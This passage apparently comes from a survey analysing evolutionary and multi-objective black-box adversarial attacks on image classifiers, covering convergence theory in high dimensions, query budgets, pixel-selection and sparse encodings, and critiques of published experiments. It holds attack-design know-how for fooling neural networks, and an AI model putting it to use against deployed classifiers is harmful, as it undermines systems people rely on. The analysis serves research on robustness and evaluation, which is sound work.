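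Confidence and perturbation size conflict much more strongly, so these results give little evidence of how well a small set of perturbations would cover that front. They do show how little computation decomposition needs when gradients are available. Five perturbations and 50 steps take about 250 gradient calculations per image, compared with about 100,000 queries in Suzuki and colleagues' first experiment. A developer who has full access to a model and cares only about success within a fixed limit therefore has little reason to use MOEA/D.

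## Convergence when an image has thousands of variables

NSGA-II and MOEA/D differ in which candidates they keep, but both rely on variation to produce better ones. Finding improvements this way gets harder as the number of variables grows, from 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image to 150,528 for a 224 × 224 image. Mathematicians have proved how much some evolutionary methods slow down as variables are added, but only on problems far simpler than an attack. The evidence on attacks comes from experiments, which rarely isolate the effect of dimension.

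### Evolution strategies on simple smooth functions

The clearest proof concerns the (1+1) evolution strategy, which keeps a single solution and repeats three steps:

1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every variable.
2. If the result is at least as good as the current solution, accept it and multiply σ by a factor α greater than 1.
3. Otherwise keep the current solution and multiply σ by α^(−1/4).

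The step size settles where about one attempt in five succeeds, since one increase then cancels four decreases.

Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers (2018), in *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces*, analysed this strategy on the sphere function f(x) = ‖x‖², a perfectly round bowl with its minimum at zero. They proved that the expected number of evaluations needed to bring the distance from the minimum down from D to ε grows in proportion to

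d · log(D/ε)

where d is the number of variables. Twice as many variables therefore take about twice as many evaluations. The proof also shows why. Even if the strategy could pick the best possible length for every random step, the logarithm of the distance would fall by at most 1/d per step on average, because in high dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of the minimum.

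*Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES* (Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to smooth, strongly convex functions, which are bowl-shaped with curvature between a smallest value L and a largest value U. In the long run, the logarithm of the distance to the optimum falls by at most 1/d per evaluation and by at least a constant times L/(dU), where d is the number of variables. The number of evaluations needed therefore grows at least linearly with d. If the curvature is 1,000 times greater in some directions than in others, the guaranteed speed is 1,000 times lower than when it is equal in all directions.

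For quadratic functions, they proved a better guarantee that replaces dU with the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so a single steep direction weakens it only slightly. For example, if a function of 3,072 variables has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in all the others, the sum is 4,071, while dU is about 3.1 million.

Morinaga and colleagues also ran the strategy on quadratic functions with up to 10,000 variables and observed a speed of at most about 0.1/d. The table applies that speed to three image sizes. The last row extrapolates beyond the dimensions they tested.

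| Variables | Evaluations to cut the distance tenfold | Distance left after 100,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (28 × 28, greyscale) | 18,000 | 0.0003% |
| 3,072 (32 × 32, colour) | 71,000 | 3.9% |
| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | 3.5 million | 94% |

Suzuki and colleagues used about 100,000 queries on their frog image. On the easiest smooth problem, the evolution strategy would make good progress with that many queries if there were 3,072 variables, but almost none if there were 150,528. It also uses every query to improve one solution, whereas Suzuki and colleagues divided theirs among 500 subproblems, or about 200 queries each. Their search therefore depended heavily on neighbouring subproblems sharing good solutions.

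These theorems do not predict how many queries an attack needs. They assume one objective and one minimum, while an attack has several objectives and a network's confidence is not convex. An attack can also succeed before reaching a minimum. GenAttack stops as soon as the label changes, so it needed a median of 804 queries on CIFAR-10, fewer than the number of variables. The theory is more relevant to an attacker who wants to shrink a perturbation as far as possible or make a whole Pareto front converge.

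Other search methods that don't use gradients also slow down as the number of variables grows. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) gives a lower bound on the error of any method that uses only noisy function values, or only noisy comparisons between two points. On strongly convex functions, the expected error after T queries is at least of the order √(n/T), where n is the number of variables. With ten times as many variables, even the best such method needs ten times as many queries to guarantee the same error. The bound assumes noise, so it better fits attacks on models whose defence randomises their answers than attacks on models that always return exact confidences.

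### Differential evolution and the span of its population

Without crossover or random mutation, differential evolution also cannot leave the affine span of its first population, which is the set of points that can be formed by combining the members with coefficients that add up to 1. Two points span a line, three span a plane, and N points span at most N − 1 dimensions. The algorithm computes each new candidate as y = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃), and since the coefficients 1, F and −F add up to 1, the candidate lies in the span of the current population. Selection only chooses among old and new members, so every later population stays in that span too. The search can lose dimensions, for example when several members become alike, but it cannot regain them.

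For example, if none of the starting candidates changes the top-left pixel, the differences between them are zero there, so no later candidate will change it either.

A population of 500 spans at most 499 dimensions, which is 16% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.3% of those of a 224 × 224 image. How much this limits the search depends on the model. If the boundary between two labels is flat near the image, and the population consists of the unchanged image and 499 random members, then the part of the most useful direction that lies within the span has about √(499/3,072) = 0.40 of the full length for a CIFAR-10 image. The smallest attack the search can reach is therefore about 2.5 times as large as the smallest that exists. For the larger image, it is about 17 times as large.

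A population with more members than variables can remove the limit. *Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms* (2010) ran differential evolution without crossover but with the recommended population of 10n, where n is the number of variables. By that rule, a CIFAR-10 image needs 30,720 candidates and a 224 × 224 image needs about 1.5 million. Evaluating every candidate once exceeds most attack budgets in either case.

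Crossover, which mixes entries from two candidates, can escape this limit with less computation. The points (0, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) lie on a line, but combining the first entry of the third point with the second entry of the second point gives (0.2, 0.1), which is off the line. Repeated crossover can in principle reach every combination of the values in the population, but it cannot change a variable that has the same value in every member.

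This freedom makes the search depend on the coordinate axes. Opara and Arabas (2019), in *Differential Evolution*, explain that crossover exchanges entries along these axes, so the algorithm behaves differently if the search space is rotated. According to *A Longitudinal Analysis of the CEC Single-Objective Competitions (2010-2024)* (2026), this dependence disappears only as the crossover rate approaches one. But at a rate of one, every entry comes from the new candidate and the search is back inside the span. An attacker who wants to change a few pixels loses little by moving along the axes, because each axis is one colour value of one pixel. Crossover is more likely to hurt an attack that needs a weak pattern across the whole image, because it can break up a pattern that works only as a whole.

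Random mutation, meaning a small random change added to some variables, can alter any value, including one on which all members agree. (Opara and Arabas use "mutation" for the difference formula.) Clipping colour values to the valid range can also move a candidate out of the span, because it changes only the entries that are too high or too low. With either one, the search is no longer strictly confined to the span. However, random changes point in random directions, so progress is slow, as the sphere function shows.

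A search that can reach every point is not guaranteed to find the best one. Opara and Arabas note that classic differential evolution lacks this guarantee. If the whole population starts near one local optimum, it may never leave, because selection rejects anything worse. Researchers have proved convergence for versions that sometimes accept worse candidates and also sample the entire space, but these versions usually reach the optimum far too slowly to be useful.

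One cause of failure does not get worse with dimension. If F is too small, the members move closer together even without any selection, and the search stops early. Opara and Arabas give the critical value as

F = √((1 − p/2) / N)

where p is the probability that an entry comes from the new candidate. With p = 1, this is about 0.03 for a population of 500 and 0.22 for a population of 10. The number of variables does not appear in the formula when p is fixed, but an attacker who saves queries with a very small population has to choose F more carefully.

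### Runtime theorems for NSGA-II and MOEA/D

Proofs also exist for multi-objective algorithms, but they concern strings of zeros and ones. In the main benchmark, OneMinMax, the two objectives are to maximize the number of zeros and the number of ones in a string of n bits. Every string is Pareto-optimal, because improving one objective always worsens the other. The front has n + 1 points, from all zeros to all ones, and the only difficulty is spreading the population along all of it.

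Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, report that with two objectives, a version of NSGA-II without crossover finds the whole front in an expected time of the order N · n · log n if the population size N is at least 4(n + 1). For n = 3,072 and the smallest such population, this is about 300 million, multiplied by an unknown constant. On a benchmark that counts the ones at the start of the string and the zeros at its end, the bound rises to the order N · n².

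NSGA-II needs a population larger than the Pareto front to find the whole front efficiently. On OneMinMax, whose front has n + 1 points, a population of exactly that size needs exponential time and keeps missing a constant fraction of the front. Smaller populations can still approximate the front well, which is a more realistic aim for an attack with a few hundred candidates.

The exponential running time mentioned earlier for NSGA-II with three or more objectives is Zheng and Doerr's result. Their benchmark splits the bit string into blocks and counts the zeros and ones in each, so the number of objectives is even. A separate example covers three objectives. NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of the front for an exponential time, even if its population is larger than the front by any constant factor. The front also grows quickly. With 3,072 bits and four objectives, it has 1,537², or about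 2.4 million, points.

*A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (Wietheger and Doerr, 2022) proves that NSGA-III covers the front of the three-objective version in an expected number of iterations on the order of n log n. The algorithm needs somewhat more reference points than the front has points. Each iteration evaluates a whole population, so there are many more queries than iterations.

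Zheng and Doerr cite two runtime analyses of MOEA/D: the first, from 2016, and a later one by Huang, Zhou, Luo and Lin, who studied many-objective versions of two similar bit-string benchmarks. Zheng and Doerr do not compare these results with their own because MOEA/D solves a set of single-objective subproblems, which is very different from how NSGA-II works. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer either type of algorithm for an attack with two objectives.

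The theorems are also hard to transfer to images. On OneMinMax every candidate is already optimal, whereas an attack has to find good perturbations before it can spread them along the front. The theorems also concern the time until the population contains every point of the front, which no attacker needs. Zheng and Doerr think the difficulty with three or more objectives very likely also affects continuous problems, but they have not proved it.

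### How rarely random changes fool a network

Random directions are about as unhelpful on a real network as the sphere function suggests. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared gradient-based and random perturbations of the same images. They trained a small network to tell apart each pair of classes in three datasets. For each image, they computed the gradient once and looked for the shortest step along it that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations and scaled them to as much as ten times the length of that step.

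In one example, a step of length 1.94 made a network mistake a cat for an aeroplane. At ten times that length, 83 of the 2,000 random perturbations (4.15%) did the same. For an image of an aeroplane, a step of length 0.39 was enough to cause a mistake, and only 4 random perturbations (0.2%) caused one at ten times that length. The largest random change to a single colour value in the cat image was over 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network received these values without clipping, so many of the inputs were not valid images.

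The table shows results on test images. For the first three datasets, these are medians over selected class pairs. The last two columns give the share of vulnerable images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations worked.

| Dataset | Input values | Vulnerable to the gradient step | Random, 5 times as long | Random, 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
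| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | Not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |

The ImageNet networks were the easiest to fool with a chosen step and by far the hardest to fool at random, as expected if dimension is the cause. The comparison does not isolate dimension, because the networks and images also differ. But the ImageNet networks had 1,000 classes and any wrong label counted as a success, which should have made them easier to fool at random.

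Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for the case in which the boundary between two labels is flat. If the boundary is at distance ε and the perturbations come from a ball of radius δ around the image, the probability that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

This falls exponentially with the number of input values n. For δ = 10ε, it is about 1 in 10 million with 3,072 values and practically zero with 150,528.

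The rates of 4.15% and 0.2% are far above 1 in 10 million, so the flat model with these distances does not describe the two example images. The boundary may curve towards the image, or the gradient step may not have been the shortest attack, since Sutton and colleagues tried only one direction per image. A flat boundary at about a third of the measured distance for the cat and about half for the aeroplane would produce the observed rates. Under either explanation, useful directions are rare but more common than the bound implies, which helps a random search on small images.

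An evolutionary attack can follow small changes in the classifier's confidence, so it does not have to find a working perturbation by chance. The changes are small because a random step in n dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any one useful direction. That fraction is 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 image, and half of the time the step goes the wrong way.

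With two objectives, the part of a random step that lies outside the useful direction also does harm, because it makes the perturbation larger. If a perturbation of length 1 points in the useful direction, a random step of length 0.5 is almost at right angles to it, so the new length is about √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12. The perturbation grows by 12%, but on a CIFAR-10 image it moves only about 0.009 along the useful direction, and possibly the wrong way. If it moves the right way, the new candidate has slightly lower confidence but is clearly larger, so neither it nor its parent dominates the other. Dominance-based selection may keep both, and the population can fill up with such candidates without getting closer to the front.

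Sparse attacks avoid part of this problem because they leave most values unchanged. Perturbations made of coarse waves are also more likely to fool a network than ordinary noise. The 1/√n estimate therefore applies to steps that change every colour value independently.

### Attacks on small and large images

People often cite the one-pixel attack first as evidence, because it succeeded on a much larger share of CIFAR-10 images than of ImageNet images. It used differential evolution with F = 0.5 and no crossover. The span argument hardly matters here, since each candidate has only five numbers and six suitably placed members span all five dimensions.

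Su and colleagues found a similar gap when they let the attack change five pixels. It succeeded on 61.28% to 72.30% of the images for three CIFAR-10 networks, but on only 31.87% for AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. Both searches had 25 variables, so the gap does not show what happens when the number of variables grows, but each position variable has a wider range in the larger ImageNet images. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so there are 49⁵, or about 282 million, times as many ways to place five pixels.

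A five-pixel attack is also weaker on a large image, because five pixels are 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image but 0.01% of a 224 × 224 image. Many of the failures may therefore be on images that no five-pixel attack can fool, where better convergence would not help. To separate the two explanations, one could give the search on ImageNet many more queries and see whether the success rate keeps rising.

A series of papers on the MOEA-APGA attack gives more direct evidence. The first, *A multi-objective examples generation approach to fool the deep neural networks* (Deng, Zhang and Wang, 2019), treats attack strength and perturbation visibility as separate objectives. Its algorithm evolves a varied set of perturbations, then applies a filter to pick one. The paper tests the algorithm on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits with 784 values per image.

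The second version, MOEA-APGA II, uses a new objective function and new rules for evolving the population. In *An Adversarial Attack Based on Multi-objective Optimization in the Black-Box Scenario*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) wrote that earlier methods were too inefficient to attack colour images. They report a higher success rate than ZOO with fewer queries. However, ZOO is a weak baseline for query efficiency, since it needed roughly 2 million queries per success in the GenAttack comparison.

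The third paper, *An efficient general black-box adversarial attack approach based on multi-objective optimization* (2021), describes multi-objective evolution as very effective on low-dimensional images but limited on high-dimensional colour images, where it makes more unproductive queries. The proposed method changes blocks of pixels together to shrink the search space. It achieved higher success rates with fewer queries on three datasets of different dimensions.

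These accounts from people who tried to scale up such an attack are useful and agree with the theory, but they are weaker as measurements of convergence. Colour images differ from handwritten digits in more than the number of values, and each new version of the algorithm changed several parts at once. The papers also use the inefficiency to justify a new method, so their writers have an incentive to stress it.

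### How to measure convergence

Nobody knows the true front of an attack, so nobody can measure how far a population is from it. A common substitute is to pool the best solutions from all runs of all algorithms and measure the distance to those. This ranks the algorithms but cannot detect a failure they all share. If every algorithm used differential evolution without crossover from the same starting population, all of them would stay in the span of that population, and so would the pooled front.

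A tester with full access to the model can use a gradient-based attack as an independent check on convergence. If an evolutionary search returns a perturbation five times as large as the smallest working one from the gradient-based attack, the search clearly has not converged, even though the gradient-based attack may not have found the smallest one that exists.

Runs also end when the query budget is used up, whether or not the search has finished. If the curve is flat by then, the population may have reached the front or gathered around a local optimum, or it may still be improving slowly. At the speed in the table for the evolution strategy, 100,000 evaluations with 150,528 variables reduce the distance by only 6%, so a plot of that run would look almost flat from the start.

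The success rate is a poor substitute, because finding one attack is a different goal from covering the front. Take the four non-dominated solutions from the earlier example: A (confidence 0.95, no changed pixels), B (0.60, 10 pixels), C (0.30, 40 pixels) and E (0.05, 400 pixels). If the model returns a wrong label below a confidence of 0.4, only C and E fool it. Suppose that a search finds the four in the order A, E, B, C. With the same reference point as before, its progress looks like this:

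| Solutions found | Image counted as a success | Smallest working attack | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | 25 |
| A, E | Yes | 400 pixels | 115 |
| A, B, E | Yes | 400 pixels | 251.5 |
| A, B, C, E | Yes | 40 pixels | 359.5 |

The success rate stops changing at the second row, although the search later finds an attack a tenth of the size. The hypervolume keeps rising, but its largest jump comes from B, which does not fool the model. A study of attacks should therefore also report the smallest working attack, or calculate a second hypervolume from working attacks alone.

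A proper convergence study would plot these quantities against the number of queries, with the same reference point throughout. Plotting them against generations would be misleading, because a generation takes two queries in SA-MOO and 100 in Suzuki and colleagues' search. The study would also repeat each run with different random seeds and show how much the results vary. Suzuki and colleagues ran their frog experiment only once, so it doesn't show whether another seed would have produced a similar front.

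The study would also need to test several numbers of variables, ideally with the same image and model. For example, the search could change square blocks of a 224 × 224 image, with one variable per block and colour channel. Blocks 8 pixels wide give 2,352 variables, blocks 4 pixels wide give 9,408, blocks 2 pixels wide give 37,632, and single pixels give 150,528. Smaller blocks can produce every perturbation that larger ones can, so the best possible front cannot get worse as the number of variables rises. If the search still returns a worse front for the same number of queries, the cause is the larger search space, since the image and model are unchanged.

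None of the attack papers discussed so far combines hypervolume curves, several dimensions and repeated runs in one study. General research on large multi-objective problems varies the dimension more systematically, but usually on mathematical test functions. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *A Two-Population Algorithm for Large-Scale Multiobjective Optimization* that high dimension makes search operators notably less effective, and they test their own algorithm on problems with 100 to 2,000 variables. Even the largest of these problems has fewer variables than a CIFAR-10 image has colour values.

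## Algorithms built for large and sparse searches

Evolutionary searches progress slowly on large images, so researchers have designed specialised algorithms. Most either reduce the number of variables or change how the search produces new candidates. Tests that change one part of an algorithm at a time are rare, but they are needed to support the conclusion developers often draw from their results, that general MOEAs such as NSGA-II cannot cope with large images.

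### Choosing the pixels before the search

Two attacks from 2021 restrict the search to the part of a photograph that shows the object. One of them, LMOA, by Wang and colleagues, minimises both the confidence in the correct label and the l2 norm of the perturbation. The attacker first runs the image through a second classifier, a small network called SqueezeNet, to compute a class activation map, which scores each pixel by how strongly it supports the predicted label. LMOA can change only pixels with nonzero scores.

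*PICA* starts with the same kind of map and then drops half of the remaining pixels in a checkerboard pattern. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so changing both is often redundant. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 variables. If the map covers half of it, LMOA has 75,264 left and PICA has 37,632, which is still about 12 times as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 image.

LMOA then searches with MOEA/PSL, an algorithm designed for sparse problems, while PICA uses plain NSGA-II. Both keep 50 candidates and stop after 10,000 queries. Each search returns a front, from which the attacker takes the smallest perturbation that fools the model.

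Both teams compared their attacks with the approach of Suzuki and colleagues, which applies MOEA/D to blocks of pixels. The table gives the share of images that the target model still classified correctly.

| Test | Before the attack | MOEA/D with blocks | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMOA, 30 images, ResNet-101 | 100% | 6.7% | 0% |
| LMOA, 30 images, Inception-v3 | 86.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| PICA, 100 images, ResNet-101 | 85% | 7% | 0% |
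| PICA, 100 images, Inception-v3 | 83% | 18% | 2% |

The new attacks did better, but MOEA/D already fooled the models on most images. No attack had a limit on perturbation size, which makes a high success rate easy to reach, so perturbation size is the more useful measure. Both papers include example images in which the new attack's changes are harder to see, but neither reports average sizes for this comparison.

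Wang and colleagues do give average sizes for a larger test on 2,000 images, which compares LMOA with five other attacks. These are the results for ResNet-101:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Still classified correctly | Average l2 norm | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 77.1% | | |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 30.0% | 0.036 | 125,000 |
| ZOO | Confidences | 10.0% | 4.82 | 264,170 |
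| FGSM | Gradients | 20.0% | 0.70 | |
| FineFool | Gradients | 2.9% | 4.16 | |
| ELAA | Gradients | 1.0% | 3.89 | |
| LMOA | Confidences | 0% | 3.96 | 10,000 |

LMOA needed far fewer queries than the other two black-box attacks, ZOO and Boundary Attack. However, ZOO is a weak baseline for query efficiency, and Boundary Attack's perturbations were about 110 times smaller than LMOA's. It is also strange that Boundary Attack failed on 30% of the images. It starts from an image that already fools the model and keeps only changes that preserve the wrong label, so it should not fail this often unless some further condition applied.

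Using SqueezeNet weakens the black-box assumption because the attacker needs a second model trained on similar images and labels. Such a model is easy to find for ImageNet but may not exist for a private medical classifier. Computing the map requires no queries to the target, and Wang and colleagues found that the choice of second model made little difference. But an attacker with such a model could also use its gradients to build an adversarial example and try it on the target. Neither team tested this simpler option. The PICA paper lists pixel selection without a second model as future work.

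The direct evidence for choosing pixels in advance is limited. Wang and colleagues ran the search on one image with and without the map, and the result with the map had visibly less noise after both 5 and 200 generations. PICA's developers tested the map on one image and the checkerboard in a similar comparison, and the changes were less visible with each.

### A mask and a value for every variable

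In a sparse problem, most variables are zero in the best solutions. Ordinary variation rarely produces exact zeros. If one parent changes a colour value by 0.10 and the other changes it by 0.20, blending them gives something like 0.13 or 0.17. Many algorithms for sparse problems therefore store two numbers for each variable and multiply them:

xᵢ = bᵢ × rᵢ

Here bᵢ is a mask bit, either 0 or 1, and rᵢ is the size of the change. With the values (0.10, −0.30, 0.25, 0.05) and the mask (0, 1, 0, 1), the perturbation is (0, −0.30, 0, 0.05). Flipping the third bit to 1 adds a change of 0.25. Flipping it back removes the change but keeps the stored value, so a later candidate can reuse it. Shao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm with Probabilistic Annealing for Large-scale Sparse Multi-objective Optimization*, credit this encoding to an earlier algorithm, SparseEA.

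The encoding does not make the search space smaller, since a 224 × 224 image now needs 150,528 bits as well as 150,528 values. The hard part is finding out which bits should be 1. MOEA/PSL, which Tian, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Solving Large-Scale Multiobjective Optimization Problems With Sparse Optimal Solutions*, learns this from the best solutions found so far. It uses two small neural networks. A restricted Boltzmann machine learns which mask bits tend to be 1 together, and a denoising autoencoder learns to compress the values into a short list and reconstruct them. Each generation then has five steps:

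1. Collect the non-dominated solutions.
2. Train one network on their masks and the other on their values.
3. Choose parents by binary tournament. With probability ρ, compress them with the networks, apply crossover and mutation to the short versions, and expand the results to full length. Otherwise, apply crossover and mutation at full length.
4. Select survivors by dominance rank and crowding distance, as in NSGA-II.
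5. Adjust ρ and the length of the compressed versions.

Suppose good perturbations of a dog photograph change either all or none of the same 500 values around the eyes. The first network could represent this choice with a single unit, and mutating it once would flip all 500 bits. In the full-length vector, the same change would take 500 separate bit flips.

The networks can only learn patterns that good solutions already contain. With a population of 50, they have at most 50 examples per generation to learn masks of up to 150,528 bits from. Tian and colleagues solved problems with 10,000 variables using 100,000 evaluations, or ten per variable. Wang and colleagues gave LMOA 10,000 queries per image. Even if the attention map removes half of the variables, LMOA has only one query for every 7.5 variables.

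It is also doubtful that an algorithm built for sparse solutions suits this problem. Wang and colleagues dropped the l0 norm and minimised only the l2 norm, which favours spreading a change over many values. If two colour values affect the model equally and their changes must add up to 1, changing only one gives an l2 norm of 1, while changing each by 0.5 gives 0.71. The best solutions to LMOA's problem are therefore probably not sparse. A mask can still help a short search, because most entries of a random starting perturbation are useless, and switching off half of the entries reduces its l2 norm by about 29%.

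Wang and colleagues tested whether LMOA needs MOEA/PSL by replacing it with NSGA-II and with SPEA2, which also selects by dominance, on two images. All three algorithms fooled both target models, but MOEA/PSL found smaller perturbations. MOEA/PSL and NSGA-II use the same selection rule, so the difference in their results must come from the encoding, the learned subspace or the starting population.

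The starting population could matter a lot. Wang and colleagues multiply the random starting perturbations by 0.2 to keep them small, and in a separate test, leaving out this step made the final perturbations much easier to see. They do not say whether NSGA-II and SPEA2 had the same scaled start. The earlier convergence results also suggest that the start is important, because at the speed Morinaga and colleagues measured for the evolution strategy, 10,000 evaluations with 75,264 variables would remove only about 1.3% of the distance to the optimum.

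### One population for success and one for size

Sparse attacks change few pixels, but often by so much that the changes are easy to notice. *Imperceptible and Sparse Adversarial Attacks via a Dual-Population-Based Constrained Evolutionary Algorithm* (2022) therefore minimises both the l0 and the l2 norm, subject to misclassification, so every valid solution is a working attack. This multi-objective problem is much like the one Suzuki and colleagues set for the frog image.

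The constraint favours large perturbations and the objectives favour small ones, so the algorithm uses two populations. One searches for perturbations that fool the model, and the other minimises both norms.

If the two populations share offspring, as coevolving populations often do, each can build on the other's solutions. For example, if the first holds a working attack that changes 100 pixels and the second holds a failed one that changes 30, combining them might produce a working attack that changes 60. The first population, which holds only working attacks, can approach the decision boundary from one side while the second approaches it from the other.

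However, if selection in the second population ignored misclassification completely, the unchanged image would dominate every other solution, because its perturbation is zero in both norms. The population is useful only while it contains perturbations that nearly work, so the algorithm has to keep it from collapsing to the unchanged image. Constrained domination avoids this problem with a single population, because it ranks failed attempts by how far they are from succeeding.

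The algorithm achieved high success rates and balanced the two norms better than earlier attacks. It also has a custom starting population and two custom genetic operators, all intended to speed up convergence, so comparing it with other complete attacks cannot show how much the second population contributes. A test of that contribution would keep the same initialization and operators but use a single population under constrained domination.

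### Probabilities that sharpen during the search

Algorithms that learn masks from the current best solutions can settle on the wrong variables early and keep reinforcing that choice. PAMEA, an algorithm by Shao and colleagues, tries to prevent this with two lists that each contain one probability per variable.

PAMEA calculates the first list before the search. It switches on one variable at a time, sorts the resulting solutions by dominance, and repeats this with different values. Variables whose solutions reach better fronts get higher probabilities. The list stays fixed, and PAMEA uses it to guide small steps. For example, to add a change, it draws two unused variables at random and switches on the one with the higher probability.

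The second list changes during the search. For variable i, the probability is

pᵢ = ½(1 − r) + r · sᵢ

where r is the share of the evaluation budget already used and sᵢ is the share of the population whose mask bit i is 1. Two variables show the effect:

| Budget used | Variable used by 90% of the population | Variable used by 10% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
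| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The population's preferences have little effect early in the search, so the algorithm explores widely, but later it follows them closely. Shao and colleagues call this annealing, after the gradual cooling of metal. PAMEA sorts the variables by these probabilities and divides them into groups, each about as large as the average number of nonzero variables in a solution. It then switches variables on or off one group at a time. It uses each list to guide half of the new candidates and selects the survivors by SPEA2's rule.

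Shao and colleagues name adversarial attacks as an application, but they tested PAMEA only on mathematical problems, signal reconstruction and pattern mining. The first list would be a serious obstacle in an attack because it takes one query per variable for each repetition. A single repetition on a 224 × 224 image would take 150,528 queries, 15 times LMOA's whole budget. This resembles estimating a gradient by changing one value at a time, which is slow. An attacker would probably have to group pixels into blocks or take the first list from an attention map instead.

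Shao and colleagues compared PAMEA with five other algorithms for sparse problems on eight mathematical problems, each at five sizes from 100 to 5,000 variables. They ran each algorithm 30 times per case and allowed 100 evaluations per variable. PAMEA came significantly closer to the true front than each competitor in 25 to 36 of the 40 cases. It did worst on the eighth problem, where its distance from the true front at 1,000 variables was 41% larger than the best competitor's. It also beat each competitor on at least eight of ten signal reconstruction and pattern mining tasks.

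They also tested the parts separately on the eight problems with 1,000 variables. The full algorithm was significantly better than a version with only the first list on six problems, better than one with only the second list on five, and better than one without annealing on six. All versions selected survivors in the same way, so the improvement came from how PAMEA produces candidates. These tests separate the effects of the parts more clearly than LMOA's tests on one or two images, but none of the eight problems involved fooling a neural network.

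### Crossover along a curve

Ordinary crossover takes each colour value from one parent or the other, which can break up a pattern that works only as a whole. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, replace it with movement along a curve between the parents δ₁ and δ₂:

B(t) = (1 − t)² δ₁ + 2t(1 − t) δ_c + t² δ₂

As t rises from 0 to 1, the curve runs from one parent to the other, and the control point δ_c determines how it bends. This is a quadratic Bézier curve, a shape common in computer graphics. The new crossover works as follows:

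1. Place the control point halfway between the parents.
2. Move it for five steps along the target model's gradient, so that the model's error rises at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
3. Evaluate several points on the curve and keep the best one from each half as a child.
4. Shrink the children if they exceed the size limit.

Step 2 requires full access to the model, so MoCo-EA is a white-box attack. It also has only one goal, fooling the model within a fixed size limit, and returns a single perturbation.

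Kim and colleagues compared it with an otherwise identical evolutionary algorithm that uses ordinary crossover. Each entry gives the success rate and the average number of model evaluations, not counting the gradient calculations.

| Test | Ordinary crossover | Crossover along a curve |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity limit | 93.3%, 12,329 | 100%, 628 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 limit | 6.7%, 28,052 | 100%, 513 |
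| ImageNet, l-infinity limit | 83.3%, 16,446 | 100%, 375 |
| ImageNet, l2 limit | 13.3%, 26,103 | 100%, 375 |

The test changes only the crossover, so it isolates the effect of that operator. But the new crossover uses gradients and the ordinary one doesn't, so the test doesn't show whether the curve or the gradients caused the improvement.

The attack's success seems to come from the gradients. Both ImageNet tests with the new crossover took exactly 375 evaluations per image, which covers one round of crossover and the evaluation of the next population. The starting perturbations were random, so a few gradient steps were enough without repeated selection over many generations.

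The curves also do not join adversarial examples during the attack. Kim and colleagues motivate the method with the finding that a curve can connect two successful perturbations while almost every point on it still fools the model. But their algorithm stops as soon as one member of the population succeeds, so both parents in any crossover are perturbations that have not fooled the model.

The curve may not be necessary to attack a single image. On ImageNet, every tested point on a straight line between two working perturbations of one image fooled the model under the l-infinity and l2 limits. The curve made a large difference only when the same path had to work on two images. About 99% of its points then fooled the model on both, compared with 33% to 37% for a straight line.

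Kim and colleagues also found that perturbations from the curve transfer better to other images. On CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit, the two end points for a single image fooled the model on 20.3% of new images on average, while at least one of 50 points on the curve did so on 34.7%. A typical point on the curve worked on about 25% of the images, so most of the apparent gain comes from allowing 50 attempts per image.

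Simpler attacks need less computation when gradients are reliable. One generation of MoCo-EA takes 345 evaluations and 225 gradient calculations, while a standard 40-step gradient attack takes about 40 of each. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, MoCo-EA succeeded on 40.5% of 8,703 images and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on 40.3%, a difference of about 17 images.

The advantage was much larger on a model that rounds colour values to steps of 0.2 before classification. MoCo-EA succeeded on 53.8% of the images and the best gradient attack on 13.5%. But rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so the control point usually stays halfway between the parents. The formula then simplifies to a straight line, (1 − t)δ₁ + tδ₂, so the population and simple blending probably account for most of this success. A comparison with ordinary crossover would have tested this,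 but Kim and colleagues compared MoCo-EA only with gradient attacks on this model.

### Splitting the variables among populations

Cooperative coevolution divides a large problem into groups of variables and gives each group its own population. *MLA-CoE* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to attacks on multi-label classifiers, which can give one photograph several labels, such as "person" and "bicycle". The attacker sees only the labels, not the confidences, and wants to hide one label without changing the others. Each image has 448 × 448 pixels, so it has 602,112 colour values.

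Because labels alone cannot guide a search from failure to success, MLA-CoE begins with a large change that already works and makes it smaller:

1. **Start.** An object detector finds the object whose label the attacker wants to hide, and the attack blurs that region. If this fails, the attack restores some regions or pastes patches of the wanted objects into a blurred image. It then moves the result as close to the original image as it can without losing the intended labels.
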